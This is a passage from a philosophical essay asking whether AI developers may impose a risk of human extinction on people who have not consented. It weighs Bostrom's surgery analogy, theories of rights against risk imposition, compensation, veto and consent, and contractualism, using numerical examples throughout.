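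For anyone who accepts the assumptions, the third premise is doubtful. How doubtful depends on the burst of safety progress, which is a guess, and on there being no other cure for ageing. Bostrom grants that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without AGI could push the best date back considerably. If people became confident that such treatments would soon remove 90% of age-related decline, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is, and a patient would want to know how likely an alternative drug was before agreeing to surgery.

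### The patient is dying, but humanity is not

Bostrom's patient stands for each person now alive, not for humanity, which has survived the death of nearly everyone who ever belonged to it. The patient dies if she refuses surgery, but if humanity refuses superintelligence, the people alive today die over the following century and their descendants carry on, perhaps to try again with better methods. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of existing people, a "person-affecting" perspective, and leaves future generations for later work. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not argue that this perspective is correct, but that he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view.

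In an older model, the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on whose perspective is taken. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found to his surprise that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. They will die fairly soon anyway, so they lose a lot by waiting. Humanity as a whole faces a much lower yearly risk of extinction and can be more patient.

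This counts against the fourth premise of the prudence argument, that humanity should treat a gamble with its survival as a sensible person treats a gamble with her life. But correcting the error strengthens the case for caution, because if future generations count, humanity should be considerably more careful than a sensible person would be on her own behalf.

The same premise has a second fault, which doesn't favour either side. A woman of forty who has a painful operation so that she can walk comfortably at sixty suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Prudence doesn't apply when one person suffers so that another can benefit, because nobody gets both. John Rawls made this complaint about utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) states the charge as that utilitarianism unjustifiably blurs the distinction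 between persons. The prudence argument and Bostrom's argument both do this when they treat eight billion people as one passenger or one patient, respectively.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% another 1,400 years would therefore pass his simplest test, because the average would be 56 years, more than the 40 people could otherwise expect. He doesn't recommend such a launch. The calculation shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and hardly anyone would think that a good enough reason to go ahead.

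### A grandmother and her grandson

People's interests can conflict even when they all run the same risk at the same moment. Suppose that success would add 20 years to everybody's life. A grandmother has 10 years left, and her grandson has 60. Launching is good for her life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 30 > 10,

which is true for any risk below 67%. It is good for his if

(1 − x) × 80 > 60,

which is true only below 25%. At a risk of 40%, her expected remaining life goes up from 10 years to 18, and his goes down from 60 to 48. Even if both are perfectly prudent, she should want the launch and he should want to stop it.

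Adding up their years doesn't settle whether to launch. At a risk of 30%, she gains 11 years and the grandson loses 4, so the family gains 7 in total. A planner who cared only about the total would launch. But the grandson might reasonably ask why he should give up four years to raise the family's total. Contractualists, who look for principles that no one could reasonably reject, would consider his complaint separately from hers.

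They disagree most about whether to launch at all when the gain from success is modest. If success gave both of them 1,400 years, her limit would be about 99% and his about 96%, so they would nearly agree. But they would still disagree about when to launch. In Bostrom's basic timing model, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best date is about four months away for her and almost thirteen years away for him. She will probably have died by his date.

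Bostrom concedes that the best timing "is not the same for everyone". Other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. He adds that many policy analysts give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, which would usually bring the best date forward. He rejects the view that people who have reached seventy or so have already had a full life and gain little from more years, which would instead give more weight to the young and favour waiting. He says people may find little to enjoy at ninety because of pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

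The grandmother may love her grandson and prefer to wait for his sake. Bostrom thinks such feelings roughly cancel out, since the grandson presumably loves her too and would accept some risk to save her. That may be true among the living, but no matching feeling offsets her hopes for great-grandchildren who are not yet born, and his models don't include those hopes.

### The developer's own prudence

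A few people at frontier companies, not the public, have most of the influence over the launch date, and their interests may differ from everyone else's. Take a founder with 40 years left, and suppose again that success would add 20. If his life afterwards would be about as good as it is now, he should refuse any risk above 33%. If he expects it to be ten times as good, perhaps because he would be the most celebrated person in history, the limit in Bostrom's table rises to 93%. His customers, who would gain only the extra 20 years, still have a limit of 33%, so a launch with a 50% risk would be prudent for him but not for them.

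Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory", but puts the matter outside the scope of his paper. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), suspects that Amodei's main motives are glory and ambition, more than money. That is a guess, and the argument doesn't need it, because a founder with entirely admirable motives could also value the outcome far more than his customers do, perhaps because he has spent his life wanting to see it.

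Self-interest can also give founders a reason to wait. Rich and healthy founders have unusually good lives to lose, so by Bostrom's reckoning they should be among the more patient people on Earth. He even worries that decision-makers who are neither old nor sick might keep putting off the launch, with each new group finding its own reasons to wait while other people die. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the desire for glory or the wish to keep a comfortable life is stronger in a given founder. Either way, the risk that suits him doesn't show what would suit the grandmother or her grandson.

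This is the most damaging result for the popular form of the prudence argument. Someone who tells a developer "you wouldn't board this plane" is appealing to his interests, and he may truthfully answer that he would. Elon Musk has more or less given that answer. If the developer understands the odds, a critic who appeals only to prudence has no reply.

### Whose taste for risk

Even if the founder thinks only of what is good for other people, he has to decide how cautious to be, because rational people who want the same things can differ about risk. One investor buys shares and another buys government bonds, and neither has made a mistake. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2023), Johanna Thoma asks which attitude to risk someone should apply when choosing for others. He might be free to apply any reasonable attitude, including his own. Morality might require a particular attitude, such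 as caution. Or he might have to defer to the people who will live with the result.

Using his own attitude to risk seems the least attractive of these options when he is choosing for strangers. A financial adviser who enjoys gambling may bet her own savings on a horse, but a client whose pension she lost that way won't be satisfied to hear that the bet was within the bounds of reason. If she also takes a share of any winnings, he has more reason to distrust her judgement.

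In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht (2021) reports that most philosophers who write about choices made for other people would have the decision-maker either maximise expected value or be more cautious than that. She thinks a riskier choice is sometimes permissible, provided that the decision-maker can give a justification that the other person could accept however the gamble turned out. Such a justification seems easier to find when every option is bad, as it is for Bostrom's heart patient and perhaps the grandmother. The grandson's case is different because he has a perfectly good option, sixty more years of ordinary life.

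The case for caution draws mainly on the work of the philosopher Lara Buchak. On the standard theory, a person weighs each outcome by its probability. Buchak thinks a rational person may give the better outcomes less weight than that. For instance, she might square the probability of success, so that a 60% chance counts as 36%. If she has 40 years left for certain and success would give her 60 years, she should refuse any risk of failure above 18%, whereas the standard theory sets the limit at 33%. If success would give her 1,400 years, the limit drops from 97% to 83%. This caution makes a large difference when the gain is modest, but when the gain is 1,400 years, only a much more extreme aversion to risk would rule out the gambles that most AI developers think they are taking.

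Buchak holds that we should be cautious by default when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she combines this principle with an idea from Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, that we can find out what is fair by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Cautious people behind this veil worry about ending up badly off, so they give extra weight to the interests of the worse off.

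It isn't obvious which launch date they would pick. Fear of the worst outcome would turn them against an early launch that could kill everybody. But they would also fear finding, when the veil lifted, that they were eighty and had cancer, and that the others had voted to wait thirteen years. Bostrom's argument about the worst off uses the second fear to support launching sooner. A full answer would have to weigh the two fears against each other and would depend on whether future generations are also behind the veil.

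Other philosophers doubt that the veil can do this at all. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Jacob Nebel objects that Buchak's method, when applied to uncertain prospects, sometimes recommends an option even though everyone affected would rationally prefer a different one. That is awkward for a theory meant to choose on their behalf. Weithman rejects Buchak's assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. A real grandson never had a chance of being his grandmother, and he wouldn't receive the gains she would have made.

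Deference avoids these puzzles when the decision affects one person and we know what she thinks. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis about AI in medicine, Zhou (2026) argues that deference is then the only appropriate response. We can't defer to all eight billion people, because they disagree. There can only be one launch, and no date will suit both Scott Aaronson, with his 2% limit, and his more cautious neighbour. A default of caution protects the neighbour but leaves people who are dying now worse off. The founder's personal fondness for risk doesn't help us decide whether the delay also wrongs them.

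### Nobody asked the patient

Bostrom's critics soon pointed out that a heart patient signs a consent form. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis omits the patient's preferences and has a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

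Bostrom replied that he had discussed people's concern for their children, and that their concern for their parents counts in the opposite direction. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged to the analysis he had postponed, and that AI might help people understand the world by explaining things better. He disagreed with the main charge. In the surgery example, "the patient presumably gets to make the final decision", and someone can still set out the trade-offs to inform her choice. Likewise, one can study what different launch dates would mean for people without taking a view on who should choose the date. He added that "processes that are not morally optimal or maximally legitimate" would probably determine the outcome anyway, so the practical question was how to nudge it.

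This is a good defence of doing the calculation, since a cardiologist can tell a patient her odds without deciding anything for her. But it gives up the most persuasive part of the surgery analogy. We approve of risky surgery largely because the patient agreed to it, and nobody has the patient's role in the case of AI. A closer analogy would be a surgeon who operates on everyone in the hospital at once, including heart patients, nurses, visitors and newborn babies, after a discussion among the surgical team. Raising the average life expectancy of the people in the hospital would do little to excuse that.

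Surgeons sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and would die before anyone could ask her. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites give his case some of that urgency. But people can be asked whether they accept the risk from AI, and in his own models the best choice is often to wait months or years, which would leave time to ask them.

Häggström's central complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", an omission he thinks "suggests a shockingly elitist mindset". He is right about the omission. Bostrom considers differences of age and wealth, concern for relatives, and more than a dozen ways in which a pause might backfire, but never whether people should have to agree before someone launches. The inference about Bostrom's mindset is less fair, because Bostrom states twice that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. But he also offers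 a motto about going fast and then slowing down, and he admitted to Kulveit that people might well quote the paper as a vague case for acceleration.

Häggström also considers a defence that Bostrom does not make, that people who would refuse the gamble are confused and would accept it if they understood what they really wanted. He calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose paternalism in every case, but he objects to giving people radical life extension when doing so carries a 95% chance of killing them all. He would not require everyone's consent, since that would amount to a ban, but he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

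### What a refusal is evidence of

The plane question is still useful here, though not for its original purpose. When the presenter Lester Holt refused to board, he gave some evidence of how he would answer if somebody asked him to take the gamble, though he did not show that it was a bad one for humanity or for Elon Musk. A developer who is about to gamble with other people's lives needs that kind of evidence, whatever he thinks of the odds.

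The strength of the evidence depends on the question people were asked. Almost anyone would refuse to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing if they could take a later flight. Many people would accept a one-in-ten chance of dying in surgery if they would otherwise die within the year. AI resembles the plane for a healthy student and the surgery for someone with a terminal illness. Asking either of them only about planes would bias the result.

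There is little evidence that is more direct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, cites an informal poll in which a majority set their limit below 1%. He doubts that they would be quite so strict if they faced the choice, but thinks their limit would still be low. He also repeats Adam Gries's observation that almost nobody takes research against ageing seriously or spends much of their wealth on it. If people wanted 1,400 years of life as much as the models assume, one might expect them to spend more on it. Häggström is confident that the average person would find it absurd to be offered a life of a thousand years in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030. He is probably right, though this is a guess.

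Bostrom gives several reasons why what people say may differ from what is good for them. They may be wrong about how dangerous AI is or how good life could become, they may be thinking of their grandchildren, or they may say what sounds respectable. He is right, so a person's refusal is weak evidence about her interests, but it is much better evidence that she does not consent. Patients often refuse operations for poor reasons, and surgeons still do not operate on them.

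A study that Bostrom cites for another purpose suggests how badly people can misjudge what others would accept. Researchers asked hospital patients aged eighty and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf consistently underestimated the patients' reluctance to trade time away, even though they had met the patients and the question concerned one year of one life. A developer who guesses what risk of extinction eight billion strangers would accept has much less information.

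The prudence argument can therefore survive with a different fourth premise. The new premise would be that someone who gambles with other people's lives should not take odds those people would refuse, rather than that humanity should behave like a sensible person. Musk's willingness to run the risk then counts only for Musk, and Holt's refusal becomes a reason for developers to hold back, even if Holt has misjudged his own interests. But this is no longer an argument from prudence, because it concerns what developers owe to other people. It also leaves people free to take enormous risks with their own lives in the hope of living longer. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky advised anyone desperate for immortality to sign up for cryonics, in which a person's body is frozen after death in the hope that it can one day be revived. Cryonics may well not work, but its failure would not kill anyone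 else.

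## A right not to be put at risk

Your friend lets himself into your bedroom while you sleep. He loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at your head and pulls the trigger, because he finds this exciting. The chamber is empty. He goes home, and you never find out.

Nearly everyone thinks he has done something terrible to you, but it is hard to say what. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson used the term *pure risk* for a risk like this, which someone imposes but which never turns into harm. Humanity is still here, so any risk of extinction that AI developers have imposed up to now was also a pure risk.

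People can also bear a pure risk while awake. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at the experimental self-driving taxis in their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) quotes his mother: "They didn’t ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." The boy was unhurt, but that doesn't answer her complaint.

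Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that your friend's behaviour has several marks of a rights infringement. No amount of pleasure could justify it, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and he deserves punishment although nothing happened. Yet he doesn't seem to have harmed you. On the usual definition, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would have been without it, and you woke up as well as ever. Perhaps he harmed you by frustrating your desire not to be at risk. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, considers this and other suggestions and concludes that risk itself harms people rarely, if ever. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, thinks it does so only in a narrow range of cases, through consequences such as distress.

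*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) summarises a more radical argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose that a toxin in the air of a factory makes a quarter of the workers ill. Each worker either has the bodily traits that make the toxin dangerous or doesn't. The 25% describes the group, and our ignorance about its members, but adds nothing to any one worker's condition. In the same way, it may already be settled whether a new AI model will destroy humanity, and a developer's estimate of 10% would then measure only what people don't know. That would not excuse releasing the model, just as the bullet's definite position did not excuse your friend, who pulled the trigger without knowing where the bullet was. Perry himself thinks that imposing a risk can wrong someone without harming her.

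### What the friend took

Aaron James thinks everyone has a basic interest in avoiding risk in certain areas of life, especially when they can't control their exposure. One way to respect that interest is to let you decide whether to put the gun to your own head. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this describes the control you lacked but doesn't explain why it is wrong for someone else to have it. An asteroid heading for Earth would also expose you to a risk you can't control, but it wouldn't wrong you.

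John Oberdiek argues that someone who imposes a risk on you acts as though he had authority over your life, and that this intrudes on your autonomy. An autonomous person needs an adequate range of acceptable options and has to choose among them herself. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps where you might walk, since each trap takes away a safe path even if you never go that way.

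A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, objects that once the gun has clicked, you have the same options as before, so it is hard to see how you are less autonomous. Another contributor compares two threats to someone sitting in a chair. A gun will kill her only if she sits still, while a contraption will kill her if she moves at all. The contraption removes every option but one, so on Oberdiek's account it should be much worse than the gun. But if she intends to stay in the chair, only the gun threatens her life.

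The reviewer's objection is weaker for AI. Your friend's risk lasts a second, but developers release one model after another, so people may live under the risk for decades while they decide whether to have children or save for retirement. They also can't avoid it by sitting somewhere else.

Maria Paola Ferretti defines a person's freedom as the range of things they can do without anyone impeding them, and she thinks a risk narrows that range. Maheshwari and Nyholm think this overlooks the person who does the impeding. Suppose your friend leaves a thousand dollars on your bedside table before he goes. You may now have more options than before, but you still have a complaint. AI companies could offer everyone opportunities worth far more than a thousand dollars, and it would be odd if that alone settled whether they may risk people's lives.

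None of these accounts is fully convincing, but we can be confident that your friend violated a right even if we don't know exactly which interest it protects. People were sure that murder was wrong long before anyone had a good theory of why.

### The right that forbids toast

The argument from rights against AI developers is short:

1. People have a right that others not put them at serious risk of death without their consent.
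2. Developing frontier AI puts everyone at serious risk of death without their consent.
3. So developing frontier AI violates everyone's rights.

Hardly anyone has consented in the relevant sense, so whether the second premise is true depends on how likely the harm is. The first premise needs a threshold for how large a risk must be to count as serious. Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of strong individual rights, when he asked how small a chance of harm can be and still violate the rights of the person exposed to it.

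On the simplest view, any chance of harm, however small, violates a person's rights. Smith tests this view with the example of a man making toast. There is some chance, perhaps one in several billion, that the toaster will start a fire that kills his neighbour. If she has a right against every risk, he needs her permission to make toast, and a driver needs the permission of every pedestrian he passes. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*, because a strict right against being put at risk would forbid nearly everything people do. It would also forbid developing frontier AI, but a developer could fairly reply that his critics violate the same right when they drive.

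Three possible sizes of the risk from AI will help in judging the repairs that philosophers have proposed.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths among eight billion people | A comparable risk to one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | Living next door to someone who makes toast |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | Ten months of American road traffic |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | Russian roulette with a ten-chambered revolver |

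Road accidents have recently killed about one American in 8,500 each year, and the country's more than 200 million drivers together create that risk. If a single AI company imposed a 1 in 10,000 risk of death on everybody, it would expose each American to almost as much risk as all those drivers do in a year.

### Drawing a line

Perhaps people have a right only against risks above some threshold, which Smith sets at one in 500,000 for the sake of argument. The risk in the toast example would then be well below the threshold, and the risk in ordinary Russian roulette far above it.

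Nozick saw why any such line looks arbitrary. It seems reasonable to set it lower for more serious harms, so that an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm (probability times severity) reaches a fixed level. The obvious choice of level is the smallest harm that would violate a right if it were certain. In Nozick's natural-rights tradition, stealing a pin violates the owner's rights. If a life is worth ten million dollars, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it is worth one cent, about the price of a pin, so making toast is again a borderline case. Anyone who sets the level higher has to explain why we may impose an expected loss on our neighbours when we may not impose an equal loss that is certain. Nozick could find no principled way for the tradition to do this.

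A threshold also permits some acts that it should prohibit. Smith describes a man who takes a hundred thousand revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it, picks one at random, spins the cylinder and fires it at somebody's head. With six chambers in each gun, the chance of death is one in 600,000, just under the threshold. With enough revolvers, it would be lower than the risk from toast. Yet doing this for fun would still be wrong, just as it would be with a single revolver containing one bullet.

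Nozick suggested that the difference lies in the activity, because Russian roulette has no social value and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith doubts this. Making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and a deadly lottery would not become acceptable because a town had held it every summer for generations and enjoyed it. If Smith is right, AI companies can't defend the risk merely by pointing out how many people now use their products every day.

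Thresholds also cause problems when a risk is spread across many people. Smith borrows an example from David McCarthy, in which a man can dump a toxic chemical in either a pond or a river. If he uses the pond, which he shares with a neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed. If he uses the river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance, and the probability that at least one of them is harmed is about 63%. With a threshold at one in 500,000, dumping the chemical in the pond violates the neighbour's right, but dumping it in the river violates nobody's. The threshold therefore implies that, all else being equal, he should use the river, which seems absurd.

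The people by the river run separate risks, so some of them will probably suffer, but only a few. The risk from AI is shared, so either everyone dies or nobody does. If the chance is one in a million, AI will almost certainly kill nobody, but it might kill all eight billion people. A threshold based only on each person's risk treats this the same as a one-in-a-million risk to a single hermit.

Even so, the threshold gives definite answers for the highest and lowest of the three odds. A one-in-ten risk is 50,000 times greater than Smith's threshold and above any plausible one. A one-in-a-billion risk would be below most people's threshold if they thought only of themselves. The arbitrariness matters mainly for the middle odds. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is fifty times greater than a threshold of one in 500,000 but below a threshold of one in a thousand, and Nozick's problem is that nobody has shown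 which threshold is right.

### Accidents that need explaining

Smith's own solution is to define risk by something other than probability. If the man with a hundred thousand revolvers kills someone, nobody needs to ask how it could have happened, since the bullet had to be in one of the revolvers. If someone making toast burns the neighbour to death, people will want to know about the wiring, the curtains and the smoke alarm. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs special explanation. He proposes that people have a right against acts that could harm them without anything very abnormal happening. Russian roulette violates this right however many revolvers there are, but making toast does not.

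The idea is attractive for AI because estimates of the probability of catastrophe are so unreliable. Critics who dismiss a 10% estimate as a made-up number could still discuss whether a catastrophe would need much explaining. If a company built a superintelligence without the alignment plan that Evan Hubinger says Anthropic still lacks, and the system killed everyone, the outcome might not need much explanation. A sceptic would think it needed a great deal, including how a computer program acquired the means to kill people in every country and why nobody switched it off. The two sides would then be disagreeing about what is normal instead of what is probable, which may be no easier to settle.

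Smith's test can also be too lenient. He imagines a high fence along the river and penalties for trespassing, so that only people who ignored the rules could come to harm. Harm to any one person would then be abnormal, and dumping the chemical might violate nobody's rights, even if there were still a 63% chance of hurting someone. An AI company could similarly test its models, monitor them and restrict access to them, so that a disaster would require a series of odd failures. If the chance of that series were still one in ten, most people would think the company should not go ahead. Smith allows that one might accept a right against high probabilities of harm alongside his right against normal harms. Accepting both would deal with the one-in-ten case, but it would bring back the question of what probability is too high.

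### Rights that give way

McCarthy accepts a right against every risk but denies that infringing it is always wrong. Suppose you fall ill and can survive only by taking a drug from someone else's stockpile, with no time to ask her or find it elsewhere. Taking the drug infringes her property right, but it isn't wrong. Similarly, making toast might infringe your neighbour's right against risk but still be permissible because there is a good enough reason for it.

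A right not to be put at risk seems hardly worth having if it gives way to someone's wish for toast. Philosophers call this worry the cheapening of rights. McCarthy also has to explain why the man with the revolvers can't cite his own enjoyment as a reason. He answers that the man intends to impose a risk, whereas someone making toast merely foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken. A stranger offers to make him toast if he will first play the hundred-thousand-revolver game on his neighbour, and he agrees because he is hungry. He has no wish to endanger anybody, but he behaves almost as badly as someone who does. No AI developer wants to put humanity at risk either, but that does little to excuse taking the risk.

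The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also thinks that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may sometimes override it. He calls the question of when they may do so the exemption problem. His answer is that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of each person exposed.

Steigleder sorts the exceptions differently. A general ban on some risky activities would restrict people's freedom too much, so everyone may engage in them within limits. Generally permitting other activities would endanger people too much, so anyone who wants to impose those risks needs sufficient reasons. Cooking and careful driving plausibly belong to the first group, and training the largest AI models seems to belong to the second. A ban on cars would immediately change nearly everyone's life, whereas a ban on training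 larger models would stop a few companies from doing one thing and leave people with the AI they already have.

The exception for driving has conditions, too. Police take drunk drivers off the road even though a drunk driver's chance of killing any particular pedestrian he passes is far below one in ten. It is doubtful that the reasons for tolerating traffic would also cover an AI risk of 1 in 10,000 when one company creates it alone. Even if they did, they wouldn't obviously cover a risk of one in ten, which is a thousand times higher.

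A developer could appeal to more than convenience, since AI might prevent many of the 170,000 deaths that occur every day. If the risk of extinction is one in a billion, the expected deaths equal about four seconds of current deaths. At 1 in 10,000, they equal less than five days, so a model that brought forward a general cure for disease by a week would save more people than it would be expected to kill. At one in ten, they equal almost thirteen years, and the model would have to prevent all deaths for that long to offset them. These figures leave out future generations, and counting them would make the comparison much worse for the developer.

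But if a right can be overridden whenever the total benefits exceed the total harms, it has no effect on the decision. McCarthy requires the reasons for overriding a right to outweigh the burden on the person who holds it by a sufficient margin. His example also has features that AI development lacks. The sick person has no other way to survive and no time to ask, and the owner can spare the drug. If the sick person could survive only by playing Russian roulette on the owner, few people would let him. A developer has even less justification if waiting a few years would bring most of the benefits at a much lower risk. If the risk were one in a billion, though, almost any serious medical benefit would be reason enough to impose it.

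### Paying for the risk

Someone who damages your fence can pay for a new one. Similarly, perhaps people may impose risks on one another if they compensate either those who are harmed or everyone who was put at risk.

The philosopher Sune Holm argues that this brings the paralysis problem back. If every infringement, even a permissible one, creates a duty to compensate, the man making toast owes his neighbour a cent, and a driver owes a tiny sum to every pedestrian on his route. The driver would have to find them all, work out what he owed each one and deliver it, and nobody could live like that. A rule that lets people take everyday risks only if they pay for them is therefore nearly as restrictive as one that forbids those risks. Compensating only people who are harmed is much more practical, and car insurance does roughly this. But under that approach nobody is compensated for a pure risk,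 so your friend with the revolver would owe you nothing.

A developer who promises to pay for any damage could not keep that promise after human extinction, the case that matters most, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A dead motorist's family can at least receive money, but extinction would leave no families, insurers or courts.

So he would have to pay in advance. If a life is worth ten million dollars, he would owe 80 million dollars for imposing a one-in-a-billion risk of death on eight billion people, which a large AI company could easily afford. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, he would owe each person a thousand dollars, or eight trillion dollars in total, more than five times what Anthropic was worth when it went public. At one in ten, he would owe each person a million dollars, and the total would be more than sixty times the world's yearly output. Even that is probably too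 low. Economists estimate the value of a life from the extra pay people want for accepting small dangers at work, and many people wouldn't accept a one-in-ten chance of death, for themselves and everyone they know, at any price.

Developers might say that they will compensate people for the risk through cheaper medicine and a richer world. People who would have agreed to those terms may have little to complain about. The rest are like a woman who comes home to find that someone has sold her house and left her a fair price for it. Nozick had a related worry about letting people cross others' boundaries whenever they compensate them afterwards. The payment may leave the owner no worse off, but she loses the chance to refuse the sale or to bargain for a share of the gains.

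### Eight billion vetoes

Under the argument from rights, the problem is risk imposed without consent, so requiring informed consent, as doctors do, seems natural. People who object to a chemical plant or a new technology often demand to be asked for consent in the same way.

Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent does not carry over from medicine to large projects. It works in medicine because doctors can treat patients individually, so one patient can refuse an operation without preventing another from having one. Engineers can't build a bridge for the residents who want it while sparing the others the noise and danger. If each resident had a veto, any one of them could stop the bridge, and almost any project that affects enough people would meet someone who refused. Planners might be acting properly if they went ahead after most residents had agreed, but the minority would not have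 given informed consent.

This is especially clear for AI, because if all but one in a million people accepted the risk, 8,000 would still refuse, and babies couldn't answer at all. Hansson also objected to the limited role that informed consent gives people. A patient accepts or rejects what the doctor proposes, but residents may want to help plan a project from the start. Someone who wants AI for medicine but not a race to superintelligence can't express that with a yes or no.

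A defender of the argument from rights can avoid part of this difficulty by limiting the veto to large risks. A universal veto forbids everything only if it applies to every risk, however small. If it applied only to, say, activities with at least a one in a hundred chance of killing everybody, it would permit nearly all of modern life. Humanity can manage without activities that dangerous, and hardly any project has ever come close to that level of risk. Many people would be happy to let a single person stop one that reached it.

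But a strict veto could stop people from reducing a greater risk. In a hypothetical case, an asteroid has an even chance of destroying life on Earth. A space agency can deflect it, but the attempt has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong and bringing the asteroid down. Eight billion people want the agency to try, and one man refuses because he thinks the asteroid is the will of God. Hardly anyone would let him decide. A strict veto would protect him from the agency's one-in-ten risk but leave him and everyone else with a risk of one in two. People who expect AI to prevent other catastrophes think humanity's position is a little like this. If they are right, one person's refusal can't be enough to forbid building it, although the agency would still need some better authority for launching than its own confidence that the plan will work.

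## Risks that everyone could reasonably accept

One man should not be able to veto a space agency's attempt to deflect an asteroid, but the agency needs more than confidence in its plan to justify overriding him. It can point out that the attempt cuts everyone's chance of death, including his, from one in two to one in ten, so he has no reason for refusing that the others should have to accept. This argument appeals to hypothetical consent, which depends on what he could reasonably refuse, not on whether he actually agrees.

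Hypothetical consent is different in kind from actual consent, not a weaker form of it. Suppose your neighbour takes your car without asking because her son is bleeding badly and no ambulance can come. You would have agreed, but you did not give permission. She did nothing wrong, because the boy might have died and you lost only an hour's use of the car. Those reasons would hold even if you were mean and would have said no. If you had actually lent her the car, she would not have needed a good reason.

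An AI company therefore can't make up for the limited consent of its users and shareholders by adding hypothetical consent from everyone else. Hypothetical consent also can't override a refusal when the decision belongs to one person, as when a patient turns down surgery. It is more promising for a bridge or for AI, where one person's refusal would decide the matter for everyone.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

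Harsanyi and Rawls differ on what a person behind the veil of ignorance knows and how she chooses a society. If a fifth of a society's members are migrant workers, Harsanyi's chooser assumes she has a 20% chance of being one, and she picks the society with the highest expected well-being. Rawls's chooser doesn't know the probabilities, and she picks the society in which the worst position is as good as possible, a rule known as *maximin*.

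Harsanyi's chooser would accept a 1% risk of extinction from AI if the gains were large enough. Rawls's chooser is harder to predict. The worst position with frontier AI might be that of a child who dies in a catastrophe, and the worst without it might be that of a child who dies of a disease AI would have cured. If the two are equally bad, maximin does not favor either option. If the catastrophe is even slightly worse, maximin rules out AI whether the odds of catastrophe are one in ten or one in a billion. Rawls meant the rule for the basic institutions of a society, not for particular technologies, so he need not accept either result.

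The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on risk expresses doubt that the veil of ignorance helps with real dangers at all, because not knowing whether a technology will fail is very different from pretending not to know who you are. This is especially true of extinction, since an AI catastrophe would kill migrant workers and billionaires alike, and forgetting which you are would not change your estimate of your chance of dying in one. The veil would affect only how you thought about the benefits, which matter more to some people than to others.

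### What counts as a reason to refuse

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles for the general regulation of behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon's contractualism has no veil of ignorance, so people can object to a principle knowing who they are. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) sets out two limits on their objections. A person can complain only about what the principle does to her, not about the combined losses of many people. She also can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

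In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker called Jones is receiving very painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. Contractualists would stop the broadcast however many people were watching, because no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as Jones's, even though the viewers' combined annoyance might add up to more than his pain.

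A contractualist also doesn't have to poll the people concerned, because she considers what Endörfer, following Scanlon, calls standpoints, meaning the reasons that people in a given position normally have. Bodily safety counts, and so does the freedom to live as one likes within limits. The man's theory about the asteroid does not give him a veto, because a veto would leave eight billion others with a much greater risk.

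Rahul Kumar has used this approach to explain what is wrong with risks that do no harm. Suppose a driver overtakes a cyclist on a blind bend at twice the speed limit and just misses her, perhaps without her noticing. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* summarises Kumar's account as saying that one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as someone with the standing to be owed justification. The reckless driver has wronged the cyclist because he drove as though he owed her no justification. A careful driver who hits her when his brakes fail has harmed her but may not have wronged her, since she could not reasonably reject a principle that lets people drive carefully.

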